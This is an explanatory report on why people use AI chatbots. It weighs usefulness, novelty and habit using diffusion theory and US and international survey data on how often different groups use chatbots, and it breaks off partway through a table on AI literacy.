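# Why people use AI chatbots: usefulness, novelty and habit among the general public

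## The question and what would answer it

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known, and Google's Gemini is another. "AI assistant" is a wider term that also covers older voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, which for most of their history matched spoken requests to a limited set of commands. A survey of "AI assistant" use will therefore include people who only use a smart speaker to set timers.

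OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recorded in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). The count reached 900 million in late February 2026. That summer, OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users, and CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* compares this growth with Facebook's slower rise. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 29, 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users.

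That figure is probably higher than the number of people using ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* drew attention to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which says the company counts signed-in users by their log-in and everyone else by a browser cookie. Someone who has two accounts, or who clears their cookies and comes back, can be counted twice. Nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of how much this inflates the total. The figure also includes anyone who used ChatGPT at least once in the week, whether they asked for one recipe or worked in it all day.

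A very large number of people use chatbots, but the totals don't explain why. Enthusiasts try new technology early and for its own sake, but other people's use is harder to explain. They may find chatbots useful. They may be acting on a curiosity that will pass, as some commentators concluded when traffic to ChatGPT's website fell in mid-2023. Or they may not have made much of a choice to use them.

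### How new things spread

The standard account of how a new product or practice spreads comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, who drew together some five hundred earlier studies in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Many were about farmers. In the most famous, from 1943, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross traced the spread of hybrid seed corn through farming communities in Iowa. Adoption took more than ten years, and most farmers planted only a fraction of their fields with the new seed at first.

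Rogers sorted people by when they adopt. Suppose the dates of adoption form a bell curve around an average date. Rogers cut that curve at its standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), which gives five groups:

| Group | When they adopt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than two standard deviations before the average date | 2.5% |
| Early adopters | Between two and one before | 13.5% |
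| Early majority | Between one before and the average date | 34% |
| Late majority | Between the average date and one after | 34% |
| Laggards | More than one after | 16% |

Rogers's percentages follow from where he divided a bell curve, so they would be the same for seed corn and telephones, though people often quote them as findings. They also apply only if nearly everyone eventually adopts, so nobody can be certain which group a chatbot user belongs to while adoption is still under way. The descriptions of the groups, however, are based on observation. Early adopters tend to have more money and schooling than those who follow, and others look to them for advice. The late majority are sceptical and wait until most people around them have adopted. Laggards are older on average and are guided by family and close friends.

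Rogers also wrote that people adopt an innovation faster when it improves on what they have, fits their habits and values, is simple, has results others can see, and can be tried before they commit to it. Chatbots are extremely easy to try. An Iowa farmer who wanted to test hybrid corn had to give up part of a field for a season, while a person who wants to test ChatGPT needs a minute and no money. Having ever used a chatbot is therefore a much weaker sign of conviction than having ever planted hybrid corn. In Rogers's scheme, people can also drop an innovation at any point, even after adopting it, and dropping it is easier when trying it took little time or money.

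Geoffrey Moore, a Silicon Valley marketing consultant, thought the smooth curve misled people. In *Crossing the Chasm* (1991) he argued that technology products often sell well to early adopters and then stall before they reach the early majority. Early adopters will put up with an unfinished product to get ahead. The early majority want a product that already works, and they want to hear that it does from people like themselves, not from early adopters. A company can therefore mistake its early sales for the start of a mass market and run out of money before the early majority starts buying.

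The evidence for the chasm is thin, as *Crossing the Chasm and the Hype Cycle, Part III* (2017), a post on the legal innovation blog Legal Evolution, shows. Moore admitted in the first edition of his book that it gave many examples but that he had "no studies to back them up". Rogers replied in a later edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* that past research did not support the claim. In his view, people's readiness to adopt varies by degrees, with no sharp break between groups. The blog's editor, Bill Henderson, agreed with Rogers about the data but still thought it helpful for a start-up to believe in the chasm, because it makes a team think hard about customers unlike themselves.

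Moore's gap may also apply to chatbots, but this needs to be checked. Moore was writing about products that firms had to buy, where a stall in adoption shows up as missing sales. When a chatbot is free, everyone in the majority can try it, so a stall would show up as many people who used it once or twice and did not return.

### The novelty effect

The novelty effect is the extra use a thing gets because it is new, which fades as the thing becomes familiar. *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024), a study of a writing tool based on a language model, attributes the effect partly to people's liking for new things and partly to stress. People respond more strongly to a challenge the first time they meet it. They concentrate harder, forgive more errors, expect less, and think afterwards that things went better. Novelty can therefore raise people's ratings of a tool as well as the time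 they spend on it, which makes it harder to measure usefulness by asking them.

How long novelty lasts varies by technology, and some technologies keep their appeal after it fades. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which health activity trackers and smart speakers lost their appeal once people knew them well, while some game-like learning systems kept theirs. Familiarity can also increase use. A person who has learned what a tool is good for gets more out of it with less effort, and may use it more in the third month than in the first.

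Under this definition, only the extra use counts as a novelty effect. Someone who asks a chatbot forty questions in the first month and ten in every month after that shows a novelty effect of thirty questions, but has also kept using it. Because a fall from the first peak is compatible with lasting use, the important measure is the level at which the fall stops, and whether that level is zero.

### Where novelty and usefulness part

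If novelty brought people to chatbots, five things that researchers can measure should look different from how they would look if usefulness did.

| What to measure | If it is mostly novelty | If it is mostly usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Use per person over time | Peaks early, then drops towards nothing | Settles at a steady level or rises |
| Tasks people bring | Tests, jokes, questions about the chatbot itself | Errands they had anyway, which come round again |
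| Who joins later | Few beyond the enthusiasts, or crowds who soon leave | People with little interest in technology, who stay |
| Older tools | Carry on as before | Lose the tasks that chatbots do better |
| Payment | Little, and soon cancelled | Subscriptions that people renew |

Total use can rise while each person's use falls, provided enough new people keep arriving. Suppose each newcomer sends 20 messages in the first month, 10 in the second and 5 in the third, and that 100 people join in January, 200 in February and 400 in March. Total messages rise from 2,000 to 5,000 to 10,500. Total use has grown fivefold in two months, but each January user is sending three quarters fewer messages. Average use per person can also mislead, because it rises when the lightest users quit, even if nobody is doing more. Both errors can be avoided by following a cohort, a group of people who started in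 the same period, and counting those who leave as zeros. The share of a cohort still using the product after a stated time is its retention.

Even a properly drawn cohort curve leaves room for argument about why people stay or leave. Some people stop because a real need has ended, like someone who used a chatbot for six weeks to apply for jobs and then got one. And when a company keeps adding features such as a voice mode or pictures, people may stay because the features are new or because they make the chatbot more useful, and the curve would look the same in either case.

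The tasks people give chatbots are a useful second check on whether novelty drives their use, but a playful task is not necessarily a novelty. People can keep using something for entertainment, as they have with television for most of a century, and a parent might ask a chatbot for a bedtime story every evening. A better sign of novelty is a request that people have no reason to repeat, such as an attempt to trick the chatbot into a silly answer.

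Late joiners are informative because they were less curious to begin with. If people who don't care for gadgets take up chatbots and keep using them as long as the enthusiasts did, novelty is unlikely to explain why they started or why they stayed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people who started in 2026 met a far more capable product than those who started in 2022, but it would still be evidence against novelty.

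Switching from an older tool to a chatbot is stronger evidence that people find the chatbot useful than enthusiasm is. Time is limited, and someone who stops using a search engine and asks a chatbot instead has compared the two, even if they wouldn't describe it that way. The absence of switching is weaker evidence that chatbots aren't useful, because some people may ask them questions that they used to ask a friend or not ask at all, which wouldn't reduce visits to older websites.

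Payment is similarly one-sided as evidence. A renewed subscription is good evidence of usefulness, because the person already knew what they were getting. A refusal to pay proves little when a free version is available, since most people have never paid for a search engine or an online map and would miss both badly. Economists sometimes address this by asking how much money a person would want for giving up a free service for a month.

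### Employers, defaults and peers

People may use a chatbot because it is useful or new, but also because their surroundings lead them to it. Rogers distinguished decisions that individuals make for themselves from those that a group makes together and those that someone in authority makes for everyone. An employer makes the third kind by buying licences for the whole staff and asking managers to track their use. Defaults are a less obvious influence. When a phone maker puts a chatbot behind a button, or a software company builds one into a word processor, some people will use it because it is the easiest one to reach. Students and colleagues also copy each other, and a person may start using a chatbot mainly to avoid falling behind.

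These influences can carry over between work and home. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a statement on OpenAI's business, describes a loop in which people who know ChatGPT from home bring that familiarity to their jobs, and their experience at work then changes what they expect from AI in private. OpenAI has an obvious interest in telling investors and customers this, but the mechanism is plausible, so use at home may have begun with an instruction from a manager.

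If people use chatbots because their workplace or device supplies one, use should depend more on what is supplied than on the person. It should start when the licence or button arrives and stop when the person changes jobs or phones. It should also stay within the product that came with the chatbot, and few people should look for a rival.

This account competes less directly with the other two than they do with each other, because it is mostly about how people start. Someone can first open a chatbot because a manager told them to, enjoy its novelty for a week, and still be using it two years later because it writes decent letters to the landlord. Psychologists have tried to describe how a first trial becomes a routine, using models of technology acceptance and habit. Different explanations can also hold for different people at the same time. If people in a group use a chatbot twice a week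 on average, they might all use it twice a week, or a fifth of them might use it ten times a week and the rest might have given up. In the second case, a single explanation of why people use chatbots would be wrong for most of the group.

### What surveys, records and experiments can each show

Surveys can include people who have never used a chatbot, and respondents can give their reasons. The best surveys use a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Opt-in panels of online volunteers are cheaper, but the volunteers are probably more at ease with new software than the general public, which can bias estimates of chatbot use. Surveys are good for finding out who starts using chatbots and when. They are less reliable on how much people use them, because people remember their own use badly, and on why, because someone who opens a chatbot without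 thinking will still give a reason when asked. Most surveys also use a new sample each time, so they can show that the share of users has risen from one year to the next but not whether last year's users are still using chatbots.

Usage records fill part of that gap. A chatbot company can see how often an account is used and what its owner asks for. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises the largest published study of such records, which draws on 1.5 million conversations. To protect privacy, software sorted the messages by type and no researcher read them, so the results depend on how accurately the software did this. The study covers only consumer plans, which leaves out the accounts that employers buy and, with them, much of the use that employers bring about. Usage records also contain little information about who the users are, so the researchers estimated the balance of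 men and women from first names. And a company sees only the use of its own product, so it can't tell whether someone who stopped using an account lost interest in chatbots or switched to Gemini.

Research firms collect browsing records from volunteers who let them log the sites they visit. These records cover rival chatbots and the older tools, so they are the natural place to look for displacement. They can miss what people do in phone apps and on their employers' computers.

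Surveys and records can't easily separate people who chose a chatbot from people who were steered to it, because their visits look the same, but experiments can. If a researcher gives a chatbot, or a default setting, to a random half of a group and withholds it from the rest, any difference in later use can be put down to that one change. Such experiments are usually small and short. Long and colleagues point out that most tests of tools built on language models last 30 to 60 minutes, so all the evidence comes from when novelty is strongest. Their own study had 12 people use a writing tool in ten sessions over three weeks, and compared each person's ratings before and after the tool had become familiar. It had no comparison group, and its participants were scientists and engineers writing social media posts about their fields, who are not typical of the general public. But any test of the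 novelty effect needs to measure the same people repeatedly, as this study did, and continue past the point where the tool stops surprising them.

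## How many Americans use chatbots, and how often

In February 2026, 49% of American adults said they used chatbots, and 24% said they did so at least once a day. These figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 people by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. In August 2024 the share of users was 33%. The true rise is probably a little larger, because Pew changed the wording of its question. In 2024 it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, so someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have said yes. In 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one, and the same person could say no.

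For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed a new sample of adults in April, August and November 2025. Between April and November, the share who used AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it this way fell from 51% to 38%. Most of the change came before August. After that, daily use rose by two points and non-use fell by four. Each sample had about 1,100 people, so changes that small could be due to chance, and growth may have slowed or paused.

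Later surveys give higher figures. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), from Elon University, found that in May 2026, 65% of adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reports the same figure for the same month, from a poll that SSRS repeats twice a month. In both surveys, 38% of adults had used Gemini and 9% had used Anthropic's Claude (these SSRS figures are from PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly*). The results match so closely that the surveys may share some interviews, so it is safer to count them as one result.

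According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?*, 57% of adults surveyed by the US Census Bureau in June 2025 said that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months.

The research group Epoch AI has also run a series of polls with the polling company Ipsos. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) found that half of US adults had used an AI service in the past week. Only 16% of those users, or 8% of all adults, had done so on six or seven days. By the summer, that share of all adults had risen to 19%, according to Edelman's report for Epoch AI, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

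| Survey | Dates | Sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | February 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 adults | Whether they "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and how often | 49% use one; 24% daily |
| NORC | April, August and November 2025 | 1,245, 1,121 and 1,090 adults | How often they use AI "for personal activities" | Daily: 14%, 19%, 21%. Never: 51%, 42%, 38% |
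| Rainie and Anderson (Elon) | May 14–18, 2026 | 1,505 adults | Use of a large language model in the past week | 65% |
| Census Bureau, in USAFacts | June 16–25, 2025 | Adults answering for their households | Use of AI by anyone at home in the past two months | 57% |
| Epoch AI/Ipsos, spring | March 3–6, 2026 | 2,021 adults | Which AI services they used in the past week, and on how many days | 50% at all; 8% on six or seven days |
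| Epoch AI/Ipsos, summer | Probably July 10–19, 2026 | 1,747 adults, of whom 1,106 had jobs | Days of use in the past week | 19% on six or more days |
| Epoch AI/Ipsos, autumn | October 9–11, 2026 | 2,015 adults | Days of use in the "past 7 days", up to "5 or more" | No comparable figure for six or more days |

### Why the figures differ

Survey figures on AI use are inconsistent, since the share of people who ever use AI should be higher than the share who used it in the past month or week. In Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026), 64% said around New Year that they had used AI tools in the past month. Several weeks later, only 49% told Gottfried and colleagues that they ever used a chatbot, and in March 50% told Ipsos that they had used an AI service within the week.

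Differences in what people count as use explain much of this, since "AI" and "AI service" cover more than chatbots. When Ipsos asked 264 Gemini users how they had reached it, allowing more than one answer, 47% said they had seen an AI-written summary at the top of ordinary Google results, and 39% said they had opened Gemini and typed a question. Among Copilot users, 61% had used it inside another Microsoft product such as Word. Someone who looks up a train time and reads the summary above the links may count as a user in such a survey without having chosen to use AI. Gottfried and colleagues asked about search summaries and chatbots separately, and found that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results, more than use chatbots. They also asked how often people "interact with" AI in general, and 36% answered several times a day or more, compared with 16% for chatbots.

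The Census figure is higher partly because a household counts if even one member has used AI. Suppose every household had two adults, each with an independent 35% chance of having used it. The chance that neither had would be 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%, so 58% of households would include a user, compared with 35% of adults. The real gap is smaller because couples resemble each other and many people live alone, but 57% of households could easily mean well under half of adults.

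Estimates of daily use depend even more on the question. In February, 24% of adults told Pew they used a chatbot at least once a day. Two weeks later, 8% told Ipsos they had used an AI service on six or seven days of the past week, although "AI service" is the broader term. This 16-point gap is larger than any change over time in the table. Pew asked "about how often" people used chatbots, which invites them to describe what they consider normal, while Ipsos asked about one particular week. Someone who considers themselves a daily user but used no AI service that weekend would count as a daily user for Pew but fall into the group with two to five days for Ipsos.

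Estimates may also depend on who answers. BetaNews' *Over a third of US adults now use AI every day* reports that 34% of just over 1,000 adults polled by Tinuiti, a marketing firm, used AI platforms daily. NORC found 21% in November 2025, using a probability sample. Different wording may explain some of the gap, and so may the bias of an opt-in panel, if Tinuiti used one.

Probability samples have this problem too. Pew recruits its panel by post, from a random selection of addresses, and interviews some members by telephone. But only 12% of households responded to the recruitment surveys. Of the people then invited to join, 74% agreed, 40% of those were still active by February 2026, and 87% of the active members Pew selected took part. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of 3%. If the other 97% use chatbots less than people of the same age and education who do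 answer surveys, the estimate will be too high. Pew adjusts its results for how often people use the internet, which should remove some of this bias.

### The rise in near-daily use

Edelman dates the 19% to August 2026, but the interviews probably took place in July. Ipsos (2026) published what it called an August poll on August 6, but interviewed people for it from July 10 to 19. Epoch AI also refers to its earlier polls as the March and July polls on the October page of *Polling on AI usage* (2026). If the interviews were in July, near-daily use more than doubled in about four months.

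It is unclear whether the 19% is a share of all adults or only of workers. Ipsos screened 1,747 adults for the July poll and put its questions about work to the 1,106 who had jobs. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) gives results only for those workers, but Edelman describes the 19% as a share of all adults. Workers use AI more than other people do, so if the 19% applied only to them, the comparison with March would exaggerate the rise. But even if none of the other 641 adults had used AI on six days, the 210 workers who had (19% of 1,106) would make up 12% of the whole sample, compared with 8% in March.

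Chance is another possible explanation. A random sample's result will differ from the true figure because of who happens to be in the sample. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95 in 100 samples give results within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, a distance pollsters call the margin of error. The calculation for the rise from 8% to 19% follows.

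1. In March *p* was 0.08 and *n* was 2,021. The standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,021) = 0.0060, or 0.60 percentage points, which gives a margin of 1.2 points.
2. In July *p* was 0.19. Ipsos dropped three of the 1,106 workers over the quality of their answers, and taking the remaining 1,103 as *n* is the cautious choice, since a smaller sample has a larger error. The standard error is √(0.19 × 0.81 / 1,103) = 0.0118, or 1.18 points, and the margin is 2.3 points.
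3. The standard error of the difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squares: √(0.60² + 1.18²) = 1.32 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.6 points.
4. The rise is therefore 11 points, give or take 2.6, or somewhere between 8.4 and 13.6.

Chance can't plausibly account for that. Even in the pessimistic version, the rise from 8% to 12% of all adults is larger than its margin of error of 1.9 points. Ipsos states a larger margin of 2.2 points for the March survey as a whole because that figure applies to shares near 50%, where the error is greatest.

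Weighting slightly widens the margin of error. If a sample has too few young men, pollsters count each young man's answers more heavily, so the result depends more on fewer people. Epoch AI measures this loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If half of 2,000 people have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 3, the weights sum to 4,000 and their squares to 10,000, so the effective sample size is 4,000² / 10,000, or 1,600. The design effect is the actual size divided by the effective size, here 1.25. Ipsos reports a design effect of only 1.02 for March and 1.01 for July, so the margin for the rise is still 2.6 points after rounding.

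Weighting can make a survey less precise. Without it, Pew's 5,119 interviews would have a margin of error of 1.4 points. The published margin is 1.6, about what a simple random sample of 3,750 people would give. Pew had deliberately interviewed extra Asian adults, so it had to give their answers less weight. Weighting can also change the estimate substantially. Of the people Rainie and Anderson interviewed, 77% used large language models, but the weighted figure was 65%.

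The margin of error does not cover differences in method between the two waves. Ipsos weighted the March sample by party and 2024 vote, but not the July sample. The March figure was also far below Pew's from two weeks earlier, so an unusually low starting point may explain some of the rise. Other evidence supports growth in those months, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size. PPC Land reports that, in the SSRS poll, the number of weekly users grew by 36 million between February and May 2026, and the share of adults using Gemini weekly rose from 25% to 38%. In a separate Ipsos tracking poll, the share who used AI tools "often" rose from 17% to 24% after November 2025, and the share who never did fell from 26% to 17%.

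The October survey doesn't show how many people use AI every day, because its top category, "5 or more days", also includes people who use it only on working days. Epoch AI also changed "past week" to "past 7 days" in the question. The March results can't be regrouped to match the new category, because Ipsos had combined five days with two, three and four. The October survey begins a monthly series that will keep the same core questions, so later changes should be easier to follow.

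### A survey that found a fall

TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?*, by contrast, reports a decline in use. Future, the technology site's publisher, surveyed 1,008 people in 2026 and reported that the share using chatbots several times a day had fallen by 31% in a year. The new figure was 14%, which implies about 20% the year before, a drop of about six percentage points. The share who didn't use chatbots at all rose from about 24% to 30%.

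The main weakness is that TechRadar doesn't report how Future found its respondents, or in which country, so there is little reason to treat the samples as random. If they were random, and Future questioned about as many people the year before, the margin of error for the fall in heavy use would be 3.3 points, and a six-point drop would be too large to put down to chance.

A change in who answered the survey could explain part of the fall from 20% to 14%. Among people who read Future's publications, 21% used chatbots several times a day, about double the figure for everyone else, so readers must have made up about a third of the sample to give 14% overall. If they had made up half of the previous year's sample, and everyone's behaviour had been the same, heavy use that year would have been about 16%. Nearly all of that year's respondents would have had to be readers for it to reach 20%. Other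 differences between the two years' samples could have the same effect.

Even after the fall, Future's respondents used chatbots more than the general public. Seventy per cent used them at least sometimes, compared with 49% in the Pew survey, and 31% used them daily or almost daily, compared with 24%. The decline may be real among people who follow technology closely, some of whom had probably been trying everything new. Future's results are weak evidence of a decline among everyone else, since use rose or stayed level in every probability-sample survey that repeated its questions.

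### What people say they use chatbots for

Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users whether they ever used them for each of nine purposes.

| Purpose | Share of users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Tasks at work (people with jobs only) | 63% | 38% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 48% | 24% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
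| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
| News | 27% | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| Companionship | 8% | 4% |

Finding information was also the most common use in other surveys. In March, 80% of people who had used an AI service in the past week told Ipsos they had used one to look up information or get recommendations, 59% to write or edit text, and 55% for advice or learning. In May, Rainie and Anderson found that 77% of users had used a chatbot to teach themselves things and 76% to research products. These are recurring tasks, which fits usefulness better than novelty.

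About half of users in both the Pew and Elon surveys also use chatbots for entertainment. Making pictures is perhaps the use on Pew's list most likely to be a passing amusement, but the same answer covers someone who once made a funny picture of the family dog and someone who designs posters for a club every month. These questions count everyone who ever uses a chatbot for a given purpose, however rarely, so they can't show how people spend most of their time with chatbots.

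Ipsos' *More people are using AI chatbots, but for what?* reports that in one wave of its tracking poll, more people used chatbots than in March, but for fewer things. This doesn't necessarily mean that people are losing interest. Newcomers with one or two uses would lower the average number of uses, and so would experienced users who had given up on tasks that chatbots did badly.

### From occasional to daily use

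About half of the chatbot users in Pew's data use one daily, another 20% several times a week and 31% less often. These figures suggest that chatbots are not mainly a novelty. If they were, most users at any moment would have tried one recently and be gradually giving it up.

Between April and November 2025, NORC surveys found that occasional users fell from 47% to 41% of people who used AI for personal activities, while daily users rose from 29% to 33%. The number of users grew quickly over that period, so the occasional share should have risen if the newcomers had mostly been trying AI out of curiosity. NORC describes this as AI "moving from novelty to routine", which is a reasonable reading, though it surveyed different people each time.

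It is hard to believe that daily use stays high only because new enthusiasts keep replacing those who soon lose interest. If daily use never lasted more than two months, the daily users in NORC's three surveys and in Pew's (14%, 19%, 21% and 24%) would all be different people, and 78% of American adults would have gone through a daily phase in under a year. Yet in February 2026, 13% of adults said they had heard nothing at all about chatbots, and roughly half didn't use them. Many of February's daily users must therefore have been using chatbots daily for longer than two months. These figures don't show whether they will continue for years, and would not reveal a slower decline.

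The 51% of Americans who told Pew that they don't use chatbots probably include some who tried them and gave up. The question doesn't separate these people from those who never tried, so their number is unknown. When Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users for their reasons, 60% gave lack of interest as a major one, ahead of worries about personal data (54%) and accuracy (45%). That 60% could include both people who got bored with chatbots and people who never tried one. Two thirds of non-users thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next 12 months.

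Frequent use can also be quite light. Ipsos asked people who had used AI in the past week about the day they had used it most. On that day, 62% had used it for only one or two quick tasks, while 6% had used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily all day.

All of these figures also depend on people remembering their AI use and realising that an answer above their search results came from AI. Records of actual use can correct for this. Epoch AI has collected ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to December 2025, shared by 5,000 American members of a YouGov survey panel, as its *AI adoption and use* describes. All of them had also used ChatGPT in 2026, so the histories leave out anyone who had quit for good by then.

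## Who uses chatbots and who does not

Chatbot use among Americans varies more by age than by income, ethnicity or sex. When Gottfried and colleagues surveyed adults in February 2026, 66% of those under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Use was almost the same among Republicans (49%) and Democrats (50%).

Some people don't use chatbots because they have never heard of them. The last column of the table leaves those people out by showing the share who use chatbots divided by the share who have heard at least a little about them. This assumes that everyone who uses chatbots has heard at least a little about them.

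| Group | Use chatbots | Have heard a lot about them | Have heard nothing | Users among those who have heard of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 66% | 5% | 69% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 52% | 7% | 66% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 35% | 11% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Lower income | 41% | 36% | 20% | 51% |
| Middle income | 49% | 44% | 10% | 54% |
| Upper income | 66% | 59% | 4% | 69% |
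| White | 46% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 41% | 16% | 58% |
| Black | 49% | 44% | 17% | 59% |
| Asian | 70% | 68% | 5% | 74% |
| Men | 50% | 48% | 10% | 56% |
| Women | 47% | 38% | 15% | 55% |

Differences in awareness account for part of these gaps. Among people who had heard of chatbots, the gap between upper and lower incomes is 18 points instead of 25, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults is 36 instead of 43. This comparison probably overstates the effect of awareness, because it treats people who have never heard of chatbots as if they would be as interested in them as the rest of their group. Some of them have probably heard nothing because the subject doesn't interest them.

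Retirement can't explain most of the remaining age gap. Retired people have no work tasks to give a chatbot, but they still look things up, and only 20% of adults aged 65 and over use chatbots to search for information, compared with about half of those under 50. Confidence is a likelier reason. Just 6% of the oldest group said they were extremely or very confident in using chatbots, compared with about 30% of adults under 30. Among chatbot users, the shares were about a quarter of the oldest group and nearly half of the youngest. But people also gain confidence with practice, so it could be a result of frequent use as well as a cause.

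The income gap probably has more to do with jobs than with the price of chatbots, since the best-known ones have free versions. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 Danish workers between November 2023 and January 2024 and matched their answers to official records of their pay and careers. The workers came from 11 occupations in which ChatGPT could save time. The share who had used it for work ranged from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers. Pay mattered much less within an occupation. Someone who earned twice as much as a colleague was about 1.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT for work, or about 6 points after the researchers allowed for age, experience, wealth and sex. Years of schooling made no difference within occupations.

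Education does predict chatbot use when researchers compare people across all occupations, including those without jobs. For *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025. Among people of the same age, sex, region and income group, the odds of using a chatbot were 1.7 times as high for graduates as for non-graduates. In the whole sample, 80% had used one in the past year, but this figure can't be applied to Italy as a whole because the researchers recruited volunteers through social media, messaging apps and newspapers, and 69% of them were graduates, compared with about 15% of the population. Comparisons between groups in the sample are more informative, though volunteers may differ from other people in their group.

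Differences by ethnicity are harder to explain. Asian Americans' higher rate of chatbot use persists when Gottfried and colleagues account for sex, age, income and education. The figure comes from 554 people, with a margin of error of 5.6 points, and represents only Asian adults who speak English. Still, a gap of more than 20 points is too large to be chance. Occupation, which the researchers didn't account for, may explain part of the gap. Among people with jobs, 60% of Asian adults use chatbots for work, compared with 38% of all workers.

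### The gap between men and women

In August 2024, American men were 11 points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. By February 2026 the gap was three points (50% of men and 47% of women), which is small enough to be due to chance. Pew's change of wording may have helped to narrow the gap, if more men than women had tried a chatbot and then stopped using it.

Men still use chatbots more often than women. In the 2026 survey, 27% of men and 20% of women used one daily. Among chatbot users, the shares were 54% of men and 43% of women. Equal shares of men and women used ChatGPT, but men were more likely to use Gemini, Claude, Grok and especially Copilot (22% of men and 13% of women). Microsoft builds Copilot into its office software, so some of that difference may come from the jobs men and women do.

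The gender gap in whether people use AI at all is usually wider in other countries. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) combined existing studies from around the world. TIME reported that an early version covered 16 studies, and that women were less likely than men to use generative AI in 15 of them. The exception was a study of technology workers in a few countries, in which slightly more women than men used it at work more than once a week.

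Three of the same researchers have since extended the work to 76 sources and more than 100 countries, according to Ethier (2026), in *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging*. Among about 319,000 people, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI. Men were thus 22% more likely than women to use it, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. The relative gap narrowed over time but has stayed at about 16% since early 2025. In the same relative terms, the American gap in February 2026 was 6% for any use and 35% for daily use. The pooled figure combines surveys of workers, students and the general public, so it describes a pattern across studies better than it describes any one population.

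Women use chatbots less than men, although the evidence suggests they need them at least as much. Tåg, Heyman and colleagues (2026) used Swedish official records in *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality* and found that women hold a disproportionate share of the jobs that generative AI is likely to affect most. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was still 12 points when they compared people of similar age, experience and pay in the same workplace with the same mix of tasks. Women were as optimistic as men about ChatGPT, and both groups thought it could halve the time an average worker needed for about 37% of the tasks in their job.

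Confidence explains some of the gap between Danish men and women. Among workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but didn't plan to use it, 45% of women said they needed training first. Men more often mentioned their employer's restrictions or confidential data. Women were also less certain of their estimates of the time saved. But when the researchers compared men and women who were equally certain, the gap only shrank from 11.8 to 10.4 percentage points, leaving most of it unexplained.

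eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* describes a study in Kenya in which women were still less likely than men to use generative AI when both were given the same access.

In the Italian survey, 87% of the men who answered (810 of 936) used chatbots, compared with 75% of the women (700 of 937). The odds of use were 6.4 to 1 for men and 3 to 1 for women. After adjusting for age, education, income and region, Savoldi and colleagues found that women's odds were 60% lower than men's, though odds exaggerate differences when most people do something. After they also adjusted for experience with older language software, the gap in use was 17 percentage points among people aged 65 and over, but only 5 points among those aged 18 to 34.

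Some of the gap may reflect greater curiosity among men rather than a barrier for women. Italian men who used chatbots typically did so for six kinds of activity, and women for four. A larger share of women's activities were for work or study (60%, compared with 52% of men's). This would fit some men trying chatbots on everything. But curiosity can't be the whole explanation, because women also used chatbots less often for solving problems and for learning, which are practical uses.

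### Knowing about AI and wanting to use it

In Pew's figures, awareness and use rise together. Every group that had heard more about chatbots than average also used them more, apart from men, whose lead in use was tiny. But Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who understood AI less tended to be more receptive to it. In six of their seven studies, they gave people a multiple-choice test about AI and measured how much they used it or wanted to.

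| Who took part | What the researchers measured | Change for each extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People in 27 countries (existing data) | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI products | No test; lower in countries with more AI skills |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four written assignments, from 1 to 5 | 0.05 lower |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, from 1 to 5 | 0.09 lower |
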